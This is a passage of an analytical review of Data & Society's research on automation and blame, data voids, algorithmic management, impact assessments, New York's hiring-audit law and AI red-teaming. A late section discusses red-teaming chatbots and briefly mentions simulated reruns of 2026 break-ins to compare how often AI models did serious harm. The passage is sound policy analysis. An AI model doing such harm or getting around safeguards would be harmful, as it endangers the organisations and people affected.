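Elish's most original point is about certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over when something goes wrong. The American guidance that Elish and Hwang quote allows three seconds during cruising flight, and they knew of no study that supported this figure. The autopilot on Flight 447 did what its designers intended when it disconnected and handed over control. No certificate covered the interaction between autopilot and crew, where Elish locates the main causes of the crash, so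 the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially fail. The three-second guidance applies to small planes and doesn't transfer directly to an Airbus, but regulators also certify airliners on the assumption that a pilot can take over.

Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information and time to recover, and that automation has made flying much safer overall. She objects that responsibility stayed with the pilots after control had spread to others. Human-factors research partly supports her argument, finding that people lose skills they seldom use, pay less attention as automation increases, and are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated Airbuses. But Elish offers no way to measure control, so readers who agree that the pilots were blamed too much can still disagree about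 how much blame they deserved.

### Therac-25 and the limits of the idea

Not every automated system that fails has a moral crumple zone. The Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, gave hospital patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. If a technician typed a certain series of commands quickly, the machine could release radiation while displaying an error that implied it had not, so the technician would give the dose again. Plaintiffs sued the manufacturer, and a *New York Times* headline blamed a "Computer Mistake".

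Elish gives several reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The press reported the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could tell that something was wrong only from patients' complaints of pain. The machine also didn't work as intended, whereas the Airbus responded to frozen sensors as designed. These explanations are plausible, but Therac-25 differs from Flight 447 in all these respects, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), people discounted the early incidents because they were too confident in the machine's design.

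A moral crumple zone also differs from a scapegoat. Managers can pick almost anyone as a scapegoat after an accident, but the designers and regulators of an automated system create the blamed operator's position beforehand, often without intending to. The concept differs from legal liability too, because Elish is writing about public perceptions of fault. A court may make an airline pay while newspapers blame its pilot. But she expects these perceptions to affect the law, through official accident reports and through people who don't use their legal rights because they think they are at fault.

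### The Uber safety driver

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the driver to do so. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

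Within days the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber had made an accident inevitable by sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she'd had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

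This outcome partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez was the only party to face criminal punishment, although Uber had chosen to rely on a human for emergency braking. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that the NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause even though its own report shows why attention fails. The car had completed the test route 72 times without trouble, and people stop watching a machine closely after seeing it succeed that often.

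But Vasquez had more control than the word "limited" suggests, because she could have looked up and braked. Police said she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was only playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another. The NTSB also criticized Uber at length for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and an inadequate safety culture. Uber therefore shared the blame and lost permission to test in Arizona, but it received no criminal penalty.

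### Whom people blame in experiments

Elish drew on a few famous accidents that she chose because they illustrated the pattern. Experiments testing whether people generally shift blame toward the human have so far produced conflicting results.

The clearest support comes from Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. They ran four online studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. The human's teammate was another human for some participants and an AI system for others. Participants assigned the human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI, by between 7 and 14 points on a 100-point scale, even when they imagined themselves as the human. Participants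 seem to have reasoned that an AI is less free to choose what it does.

The researchers didn't register their predictions in advance, and the result doesn't by itself show that the blame was misplaced. Someone who thinks software can't be morally responsible has good reason to give the human a larger share of it. Elish would agree, but would want some of that share to go to the people who designed the software.

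Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business files. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

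One participant had given 15 percent of the blame to the AI, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 10 to the victim. In the second round, the company's share fell to 30 percent, while the user's rose to 45 and the victim's to 25. In 73 percent of the cases in which someone had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the user or victim instead of the company. Much of this happened because people scaled up the remaining shares to reach 100 percent. After correcting for that, a shift toward the user or victim remained in 27 percent of cases. This is the nearest thing to a moral crumple zone in a controlled experiment, but it appeared in only a minority of the cases in which someone had blamed the AI, which were themselves a minority, and it includes blame shifted to victims, who aren't operators.

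Earlier studies that Nguyen and colleagues review disagree about whether people blame automated drivers more than human ones. In one study of driving teams, people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both had made mistakes. In another, people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. The results probably conflict partly because the studies asked different questions. Asking who is worse for making the same mistake encourages people to judge a machine harshly, while asking them to divide responsibility within a team draws their attention to who was supposed to be in charge.

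In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, the last of which always ended in a crash. An AI system offered them six, four, two or only one of the possible actions. People offered only one action felt less responsible than the rest, while those offered two felt about as responsible as those offered six.

That second result raises a problem for laws that require human oversight of AI. A designer could give the overseer two buttons, one of them useless, and the overseer might still accept responsibility for the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Kroll and colleagues make the broader complaint that common AI safety measures, such as monitoring after release, push responsibility onto front-line developers and users. None of the experiments tests the part of Elish's theory about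 news coverage after a real disaster, which would be much harder to study experimentally.

### Data voids and manipulated media

Between 2017 and 2020 the institute also studied how people exploit search engines, social media and the press to spread propaganda. This affected journalists and members of the public, who relied on automated rankings that others had learned to manipulate.

A data void is a search term with few good results, which manipulators can fill with their own material. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term in 2018. Golebiewski and boyd (2018) point out in *Data Voids* that far more people search for "basketball" than for "underwater basket weaving", and far more material exists about it. Most voids do no harm because few people search for them. They become dangerous when an event leads many people to search for the same term.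 Few people had ever searched for Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town, before a gunman killed worshippers in a church there in November 2017. While reporters were still establishing the facts, extremists posted claims linking the killer to left-wing activists, so that people who searched for the town would find those claims.

Some manipulators invent the search terms themselves. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls groups that built a body of material around new phrases, as if inviting people "down the rabbit hole". Golebiewski worked for a search company, which gave the pair an unusual view of how search fails. It also meant that a search company employee was helping to define the problem, with evidence that outsiders could not easily check.

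In *Media Manipulation and Disinformation Online* (2017), Marwick and Lewis surveyed the groups involved, from trolls and conspiracy theorists to white nationalists. Their main finding was that far-right groups practiced "attention hacking" by using memes, bots and coordinated posting to make fringe ideas look popular, and by targeting journalists who would then report on those ideas. News organizations were vulnerable because they depended on social media and audience figures and favored novelty.

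*The Oxygen of Amplification* (Phillips, 2018) examines the same problem through long interviews with reporters. They described pressure to attract page views and disgust at having spread extremist ideas by accident. In a passage quoted by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, Phillips writes that journalists helped the far right "just by showing up for work and doing their jobs as assigned". The interviews are good evidence of how newsrooms made these decisions, but they can't establish how many readers the coverage persuaded or whether withholding coverage would have worked better.

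In *Alternative Influence* (2018), Rebecca Lewis traced guest appearances on YouTube among about 65 political commentators, from mainstream conservatives and libertarians to open white nationalists. She argued that guest appearances could lead viewers from a host they trusted to more extreme ones, and that the hosts gained credibility by behaving like ordinary online celebrities.

The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips objected to explanations in which YouTube converts viewers, and proposed looking at supply and demand instead. They argued that YouTube makes political video cheap to produce, and that some viewers already wanted far-right content that television didn't offer. Using view counts, they found that the audience for far-right videos had peaked in 2017, before Lewis published. This seriously challenges any claim that the network was steadily drawing people in.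 It is less of a challenge to her account of how commentators cooperated, because she mapped who appeared with whom and did not measure what viewers did next.

In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), Britt Paris and Joan Donovan compared faked recordings with older disputes over photographic evidence. They covered both deepfakes, which are made or altered with AI, and cheap fakes, which need only ordinary editing or a false caption. In one cheap fake from 2019, someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the House of Representatives, to make her seem drunk. Paris and Donovan concluded that better detection software would not be enough, because people decide what to trust through courts, newsrooms and other institutions.

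Generative AI has since made sophisticated fakes cheap to make too, which weakens the distinction but not the argument about institutions. *Scam GPT* (2025), by Lana Swartz, Alice Marwick and Kate Larson, applies similar reasoning to fraud. AI helps criminals write convincing messages and imitate voices at scale, but the scams also depend on loneliness, financial insecurity and the shame that stops victims from reporting them.

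### Software as the boss

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. For Data & Society's early research on it, Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark (2016) read Uber drivers' online forums and interviewed drivers about the app. Uber called the drivers independent, but it set the fares, hid a passenger's destination until the driver had accepted the trip, and could remove drivers whose ratings fell too low. It also knew far more about demand and pay than the drivers did.

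A related paper, *Discriminating Tastes*, won a prize at an Oxford conference in 2016, according to Data & Society. Rosenblat, Hwang and two colleagues argued that if passengers give lower ratings to drivers of some races, a company that dismisses people by rating can discriminate without any manager making a biased decision. This identifies a gap in employment law but doesn't measure how often drivers lose work because of passengers' prejudice. Rosenblat and Hwang also compared drivers in different regions and found that local politics and drivers' reasons for working affected how they fared, so working conditions on the same app can differ between cities.

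Aiha Nguyen extended the analysis to hourly and low-wage work in *The Constant Boss* (2021). She argued that digital monitoring lets employers speed up work and shift costs and risks onto workers, and that constant data collection gives managers a reach that a supervisor walking the floor never had.

Alexandra Mateescu's home-care study, also from 2021, has the most specific evidence. To prevent fraud, Congress passed a law in 2016 requiring states to electronically verify many of the home visits paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Many aides must now check in and out through an app that records their location. Through interviews, Mateescu found that aides spent unpaid time correcting the app's errors and sometimes waited for their wages. Some disabled clients felt confined to their homes, because going out with an aide could make a visit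 look suspicious. Like Elish's pilots, the aides had to account for failures in a system they didn't control. Interviews can't measure how much fraud the system prevented, which lawmakers would need to know to weigh its benefits against these harms.

### Generative AI and work

Data & Society's recent labor research began with hiring audits and then moved to what happens to people on the job. *Beyond the Hype* describes the institute's primer *Generative AI and Labor* as an alternative to speculation about mass unemployment or endless efficiency. The primer covers how the technology affects workers' expertise, pay and professional ethics, and who is accountable for the work. A worker can keep a job and still lose on all of these, for instance if an employer starts paying a writer less to edit a machine's draft.

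A later primer, *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, attributes the spread of AI at work to "weaponized efficiency", the capture of institutions, the erosion of occupations, and racial and structural inequality. These labels are judgmental. The first implies that an employer who uses AI to save time is in the wrong, and a researcher who starts from that assumption may overlook workers who are glad of the help. Akanegbu's 2026 report on Black workers in Atlanta, *(404) Job Not Found*, is easier to check because its subject is narrower. Akanegbu examines both the label "AI literate" and the AI training these workers receive.

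Employment statistics can reveal gaps that interviews cannot. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement of workers overall. Applicants interviewed about their job search rarely know why an employer rejected them, and when a company decides not to create a job, there is no worker to interview. A study of one group in one city also cannot show whether that group is doing worse than others.

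But the 19 percent figure doesn't show what employers did. They might have given junior tasks to AI, or cut entry-level hiring in the same occupations for other reasons. Interviews with hiring managers and young applicants in those occupations could help separate these explanations, particularly if researchers used the employment data to choose workplaces. The figure also leaves out people who kept their jobs but now work under closer monitoring or for less pay. Data & Society is starting a study across several industries in 2026, partly to "identify constituencies for engagement and organizing". Workers who are ready to organize are likely to have more complaints than their colleagues, so the study's value as evidence will depend on whom the researchers recruit.

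## Impact assessments, audits, red-teaming and their use in policy

Pilots, drivers and home-care aides were held responsible for systems that other people had designed. Much of Data & Society's policy work aims to hold the designers and buyers responsible instead, which the institute calls algorithmic accountability. In *Algorithmic Accountability*, Caplan, Donovan and colleagues (2018) define this as assigning responsibility for how an algorithm is made and its effects on society, with some means of redress if it causes harm. They wrote the primer for a briefing of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning Democrats.

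The main example is COMPAS, software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, had shown that its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white defendants. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants high-risk and white defendants low-risk.

Both sides could be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose police later rearrest 50 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, the software flags 60 percent of the people who will be rearrested, and 60 percent of its flags are correct. It then wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who won't be rearrested, or 40 percent, but only 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10 percent. Caplan and colleagues blame the stalemate on the lack of a public standard of fairness, which left Northpointe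 free to choose its own. A standard would have helped, but whoever wrote it would have had to decide which of these rates could differ between groups.

### What an impact assessment needs

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured study of whom a system may harm and how, done to inform decisions about its use. *Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) examines five older kinds of impact assessment to find out what makes such studies work. These cover the environment, city budgets, human rights, privacy and data protection. The report finds ten components in all five.

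| Component | What has to be settled |
|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Which law or accepted norm gives the assessment force |
| Actor and forum | Who must answer, and to whom |
| Catalyzing event | What triggers an assessment |
| Time frame | Whether it comes before or after launch, and how often |
| Public access | Who can read the results |
| Public consultation | Whose views the assessors seek, and how |
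| Method | How the assessors predict or measure effects |
| Assessors | Who does the work, and how independent they are |
| Impacts | Which effects count, and by what measure |
| Harms and redress | What people actually suffer, and how they get a remedy |

The relationship between actor and forum matters most. The actor must explain its conduct to the forum, which can question and judge the actor and impose consequences. In 2014, for example, the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. It hired consultants, who compared the plan with a smaller project and with no project. The Bureau of Land Management, the forum in this case, published their findings and took public comments. It could have refused the permit but granted it.

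In 2018, Facebook assessed its role in Myanmar, where violence had driven more than half a million Rohingya into Bangladesh. It hired consultants, who interviewed about 60 people and reported on rights such as security and privacy. Their report doesn't contain the word "refugee", and no outside forum could make Facebook act on the recommendations. Moss and colleagues conclude that voluntary audits can be useful but don't make a company accountable, because the company judges itself.

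They also separate impacts from harms. An impact is something an assessor can measure, such as a hiring program's different error rates for men and women. The harm is being unfairly turned down for the job. Measured impacts are a worse guide to harm when a system causes harm by working properly. Facial recognition that is equally accurate for everyone would pass a test for biased errors, but police could still use it to identify people at a protest.

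Moss and colleagues don't recommend one arrangement of the ten components, because they think each field has to work out its own through negotiation, law and court cases. Environmental assessment developed in roughly this way, but their position gives little help to an official who has to write a rule this year.

### Cameras in San José

The institute tried out its ideas in the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, which it launched in May 2023. The lab ran pilots with the city of San José, a South African organization that supports survivors of gender-based violence, and a wellness company in San Francisco.

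San José was testing cameras mounted on city vehicles, with software to spot potholes, dumped trash and cars parked for more than 72 hours. The software was also being trained to detect tents and vehicles that people lived in. The city's privacy office worked with the lab to consult community organizations before any wider rollout. Most of the residents they heard from worked for immigrant rights. The city itself contacted groups representing homeless people.

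Under a session plan from the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, city staff presented the technology, and a facilitator then asked for first reactions. Participants spent 15 minutes on their hopes, 15 on their concerns and 15 on what they expected the city to do about data use, access, storage and protection for their communities.

Young and Kneese (2025) report in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that many residents feared the city would use the software to punish people living in vehicles instead of finding them housing. Residents also raised concerns about high rents and long waits for shelter. The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* gave some reason for concern. It barred the city from using the footage to identify individuals or investigate immigration status, but police could ask for stored footage.

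While the assessment was under way in 2024, *The Guardian* ran a front-page story describing the pilot as the first of its kind in the country. After a public outcry, the city dropped its focus on encampments and lived-in vehicles and turned to road safety, which residents had named as a priority. Young and Kneese say that the article did more than their assessment to make the city act.

There was also a technical reason to drop encampment detection. The US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports 97 percent accuracy for potholes but only 12.5 percent for lived-in vehicles. It attributes the removal to limited capacity and privacy concerns. The change may also have been less complete than Young and Kneese suggest. The City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy*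 (September 2025) still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the software was trained to detect, though this may describe the first phase. A later account of the second phase, StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects*, mentions only street hazards.

The residents still raised a problem that the accuracy figures could not show, which is that a better detector would also have made it easier to penalize people for living in their cars. An engineer who saw only the 12.5 percent figure would try to improve the detector.

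By the 2021 standard, though, this was consultation, not accountability, because the city was both the actor and the body deciding what to do with the findings, and residents couldn't stop it. The lab came to call its work "impact engagement". Its guide for other governments, Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), provides scripts for an introductory class on AI and a discussion of the proposed system, and templates for analyzing the answers and publishing a report. It recommends interpreters, childcare and gift cards for participants. The guide states that the process doesn't measure the changes a system causes, so a city would need other methods to find out whether the predicted harms occurred.

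### New York's law on hiring software

A bias audit is narrower and tests whether a system's outcomes differ between groups such as sexes or races. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require one for commercial AI systems. Employers that use certain hiring software must have it checked by an independent auditor every year, publish the results and notify applicants.

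The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If software advances 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer with a low ratio to change anything.

Researchers from Data & Society worked with outside colleagues on two studies of the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as a job applicant would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The researchers couldn't show that this meant widespread lawbreaking, because the law applies only when software substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer that decides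 its recruiters give other factors more weight than the software's score doesn't have to publish anything. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has posted nothing and someone looking at its website can't tell whether it is breaking the law, is exempt or doesn't use such software.

Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them. The few public audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general.

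For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts involved with the law. The interviewees described industry lobbying that had narrowed the law's scope, trouble getting data from employers and vendors, and disagreement about who counted as an auditor. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but they help explain why so few audits appeared. Data & Society reports that the research won a best-paper award at a leading conference on fairness in computing.

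In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that supported the same conclusion. The city department that enforces Local Law 144 had reviewed 32 companies and found one out of compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department mostly waited for complaints, although applicants seldom know that software has screened them. Unlike the San José assessment, Local Law 144 had a forum with legal power, but the department, which served as that forum, barely used its power.

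### What red-teaming can and can't find

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws. In August 2023, thousands of people tried to break chatbots at a hacker conference in Las Vegas, with White House support. Friedler, Singh and colleagues responded that October with a policy brief, *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023).

The brief acknowledges that red-teaming works well when everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. A tester can check whether a chatbot reveals private data or a safeguard is easy to get around. Red-teaming works less well for harms that nobody has defined in advance or that develop only after an institution starts using the system. A tester who types prompts into a benefits chatbot won't discover that the agency has closed the office where people used to appeal. The brief therefore calls for using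 red-teaming alongside impact assessments, outside audits and public participation.

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and observed three public red-teaming events. They focused on who takes part and who decides what counts as harm, rather than on what such testing can find. They want the public to help make those decisions, not only to test finished products without pay. Interviews and observation suit questions about how people do this work. They can't show whether members of the public find more serious flaws than specialists do, which a company would want to know when deciding whom to invite.

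Technical testing can also measure dangers that a public workshop would probably not reveal. After the break-ins of summer 2026, Anthropic reran its worst case in simulation, which let it compare how often different models did serious harm.

This fits the 2023 brief better than it might seem, because by the time of the reruns the testers had a clear definition of failure, and Friedler and colleagues expected such testing to work under that condition. Anthropic's earlier audits had not included a situation like this one and gave no warning. But the reruns also make it harder to treat technical evaluation as a distraction, because a regulator that relied on consultation alone could not have told the safer models from the more dangerous one. To estimate the damage in a real company, researchers would also have to study how quickly its security staff notice an intrusion and what depends on the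 network.

### When an audit takes the place of change

Chen warned in 2023 that a focus on "safety" would reduce the politics of AI to audits and paperwork. The Methods Lab's staff shared this worry, and in Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024) they ask whether they are reducing harm "even as we risk inadvertently rubber stamping harmful systems". They refuse to certify any system as safe. In one pilot, the product changed drastically twenty minutes before the first workshop, and in others their contacts lost their jobs partway through.

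However, some partners said the researchers' presence allowed them to slow a project down or say no to it. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, which reviews all three pilots, warns of assessment "sliding into symbolism" when no law, institution or outside pressure makes anyone act on the findings.

Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report to senior officials, hold sessions in public and work with journalists. They admit that this could lose assessors the cooperation they need, since a city that expects hostile coverage may deny them access. A law could solve this by requiring access, but experience in New York shows that a legal duty achieves little if employers decide whether it applies to them and the enforcing agency seldom checks.

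In San José, residents got a narrower project, but the cameras stayed and the program expanded with a $260,000 grant. Residents also complained about rent and shelter, which an assessment of cameras couldn't settle. The assessment didn't cause the neglect of those problems, but a city could cite the sessions as proof that it had listened.

### What policymakers have taken up

Submitting advice is the easiest kind of policy work to document. Data & Society's *Policy Engagement* (2024) lists seven formal responses to federal agencies and White House offices, along with briefs, letters and op-eds. The institute sometimes describes this work generously. The executive director's letter in its latest annual report refers to "congressional testimony", but the same report later describes this as a written statement for the record, which isn't evidence that any lawmaker read it.

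Evidence that officials adopted the advice is thinner. Haven's seat on the national AI advisory committee is a weak sign of influence, because the committee makes its recommendations jointly and the government can ignore them. Friedler and Chen also commented on the Biden administration's draft rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The final rules, issued in March 2024, required impact assessments for systems that affect people's rights or safety, but the draft already included this requirement, so their comment can't have been its source. The Trump administration replaced the rules in April 2025 but kept impact assessments for "high-impact" uses. Data & Society was only one of many groups promoting these assessments.

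The strongest case for adoption comes from local government, where the institute made its toolkit with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies in which San José has a leading role. Data & Society says the partnership helped bring AI resources and educational materials to more than 900 public bodies. The institute's figure counts bodies that could receive the materials, not those that held a session or changed a decision as a result.

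Policy outcomes are even harder to attribute to Data & Society. One of the "Myths of AI" briefs, by Chen and Serena Oduro, opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove such a ban from a budget bill, but state officials from both parties had also opposed it. In the same annual report, Data & Society says it worked with leaders in Colorado and California to assess where AI helps or harms communities. The report's link for Colorado leads to an article about the state delaying its AI law under pressure from the technology industry.

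In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) question the idea that good evidence only needs clearer presentation to influence policy. They find in two case studies that sociotechnical research enters AI governance through meaningful relationships between researchers and policymakers. Three of the four work at Data & Society, so they know such relationships well but are also assessing their own profession. If they are right, public documents will understate the institute's influence, because much of it happens in conversation. That influence will also be fragile, since the officials who know the researchers may leave after an election.

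Two briefs from 2026 are too recent to judge by their results. The one on mental-health chatbots, published in March, recommends that states limit how companies design the chatbots and hold companies accountable for harm. It draws on more than a year of interviews with users, therapists and developers. The users generally knew they were talking to software, and liked that it was cheap, always available and didn't judge them. This supports the institute's argument to the Food and Drug Administration that a notice saying "this is AI" is not enough, because it tells these users something they generally already knew. In its account of the work, Data & Society names no state that has adopted the recommendations.

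*Pennsylvania's Power* defends local governments' authority over data centers, arguing that towns are a necessary check on who pays for the centers and who benefits. For both subjects, the institute issued its recommendations first and scheduled the full research report for late 2026. This may suit legislators who want to act quickly, but they have to take a position before they can examine all the evidence behind it.
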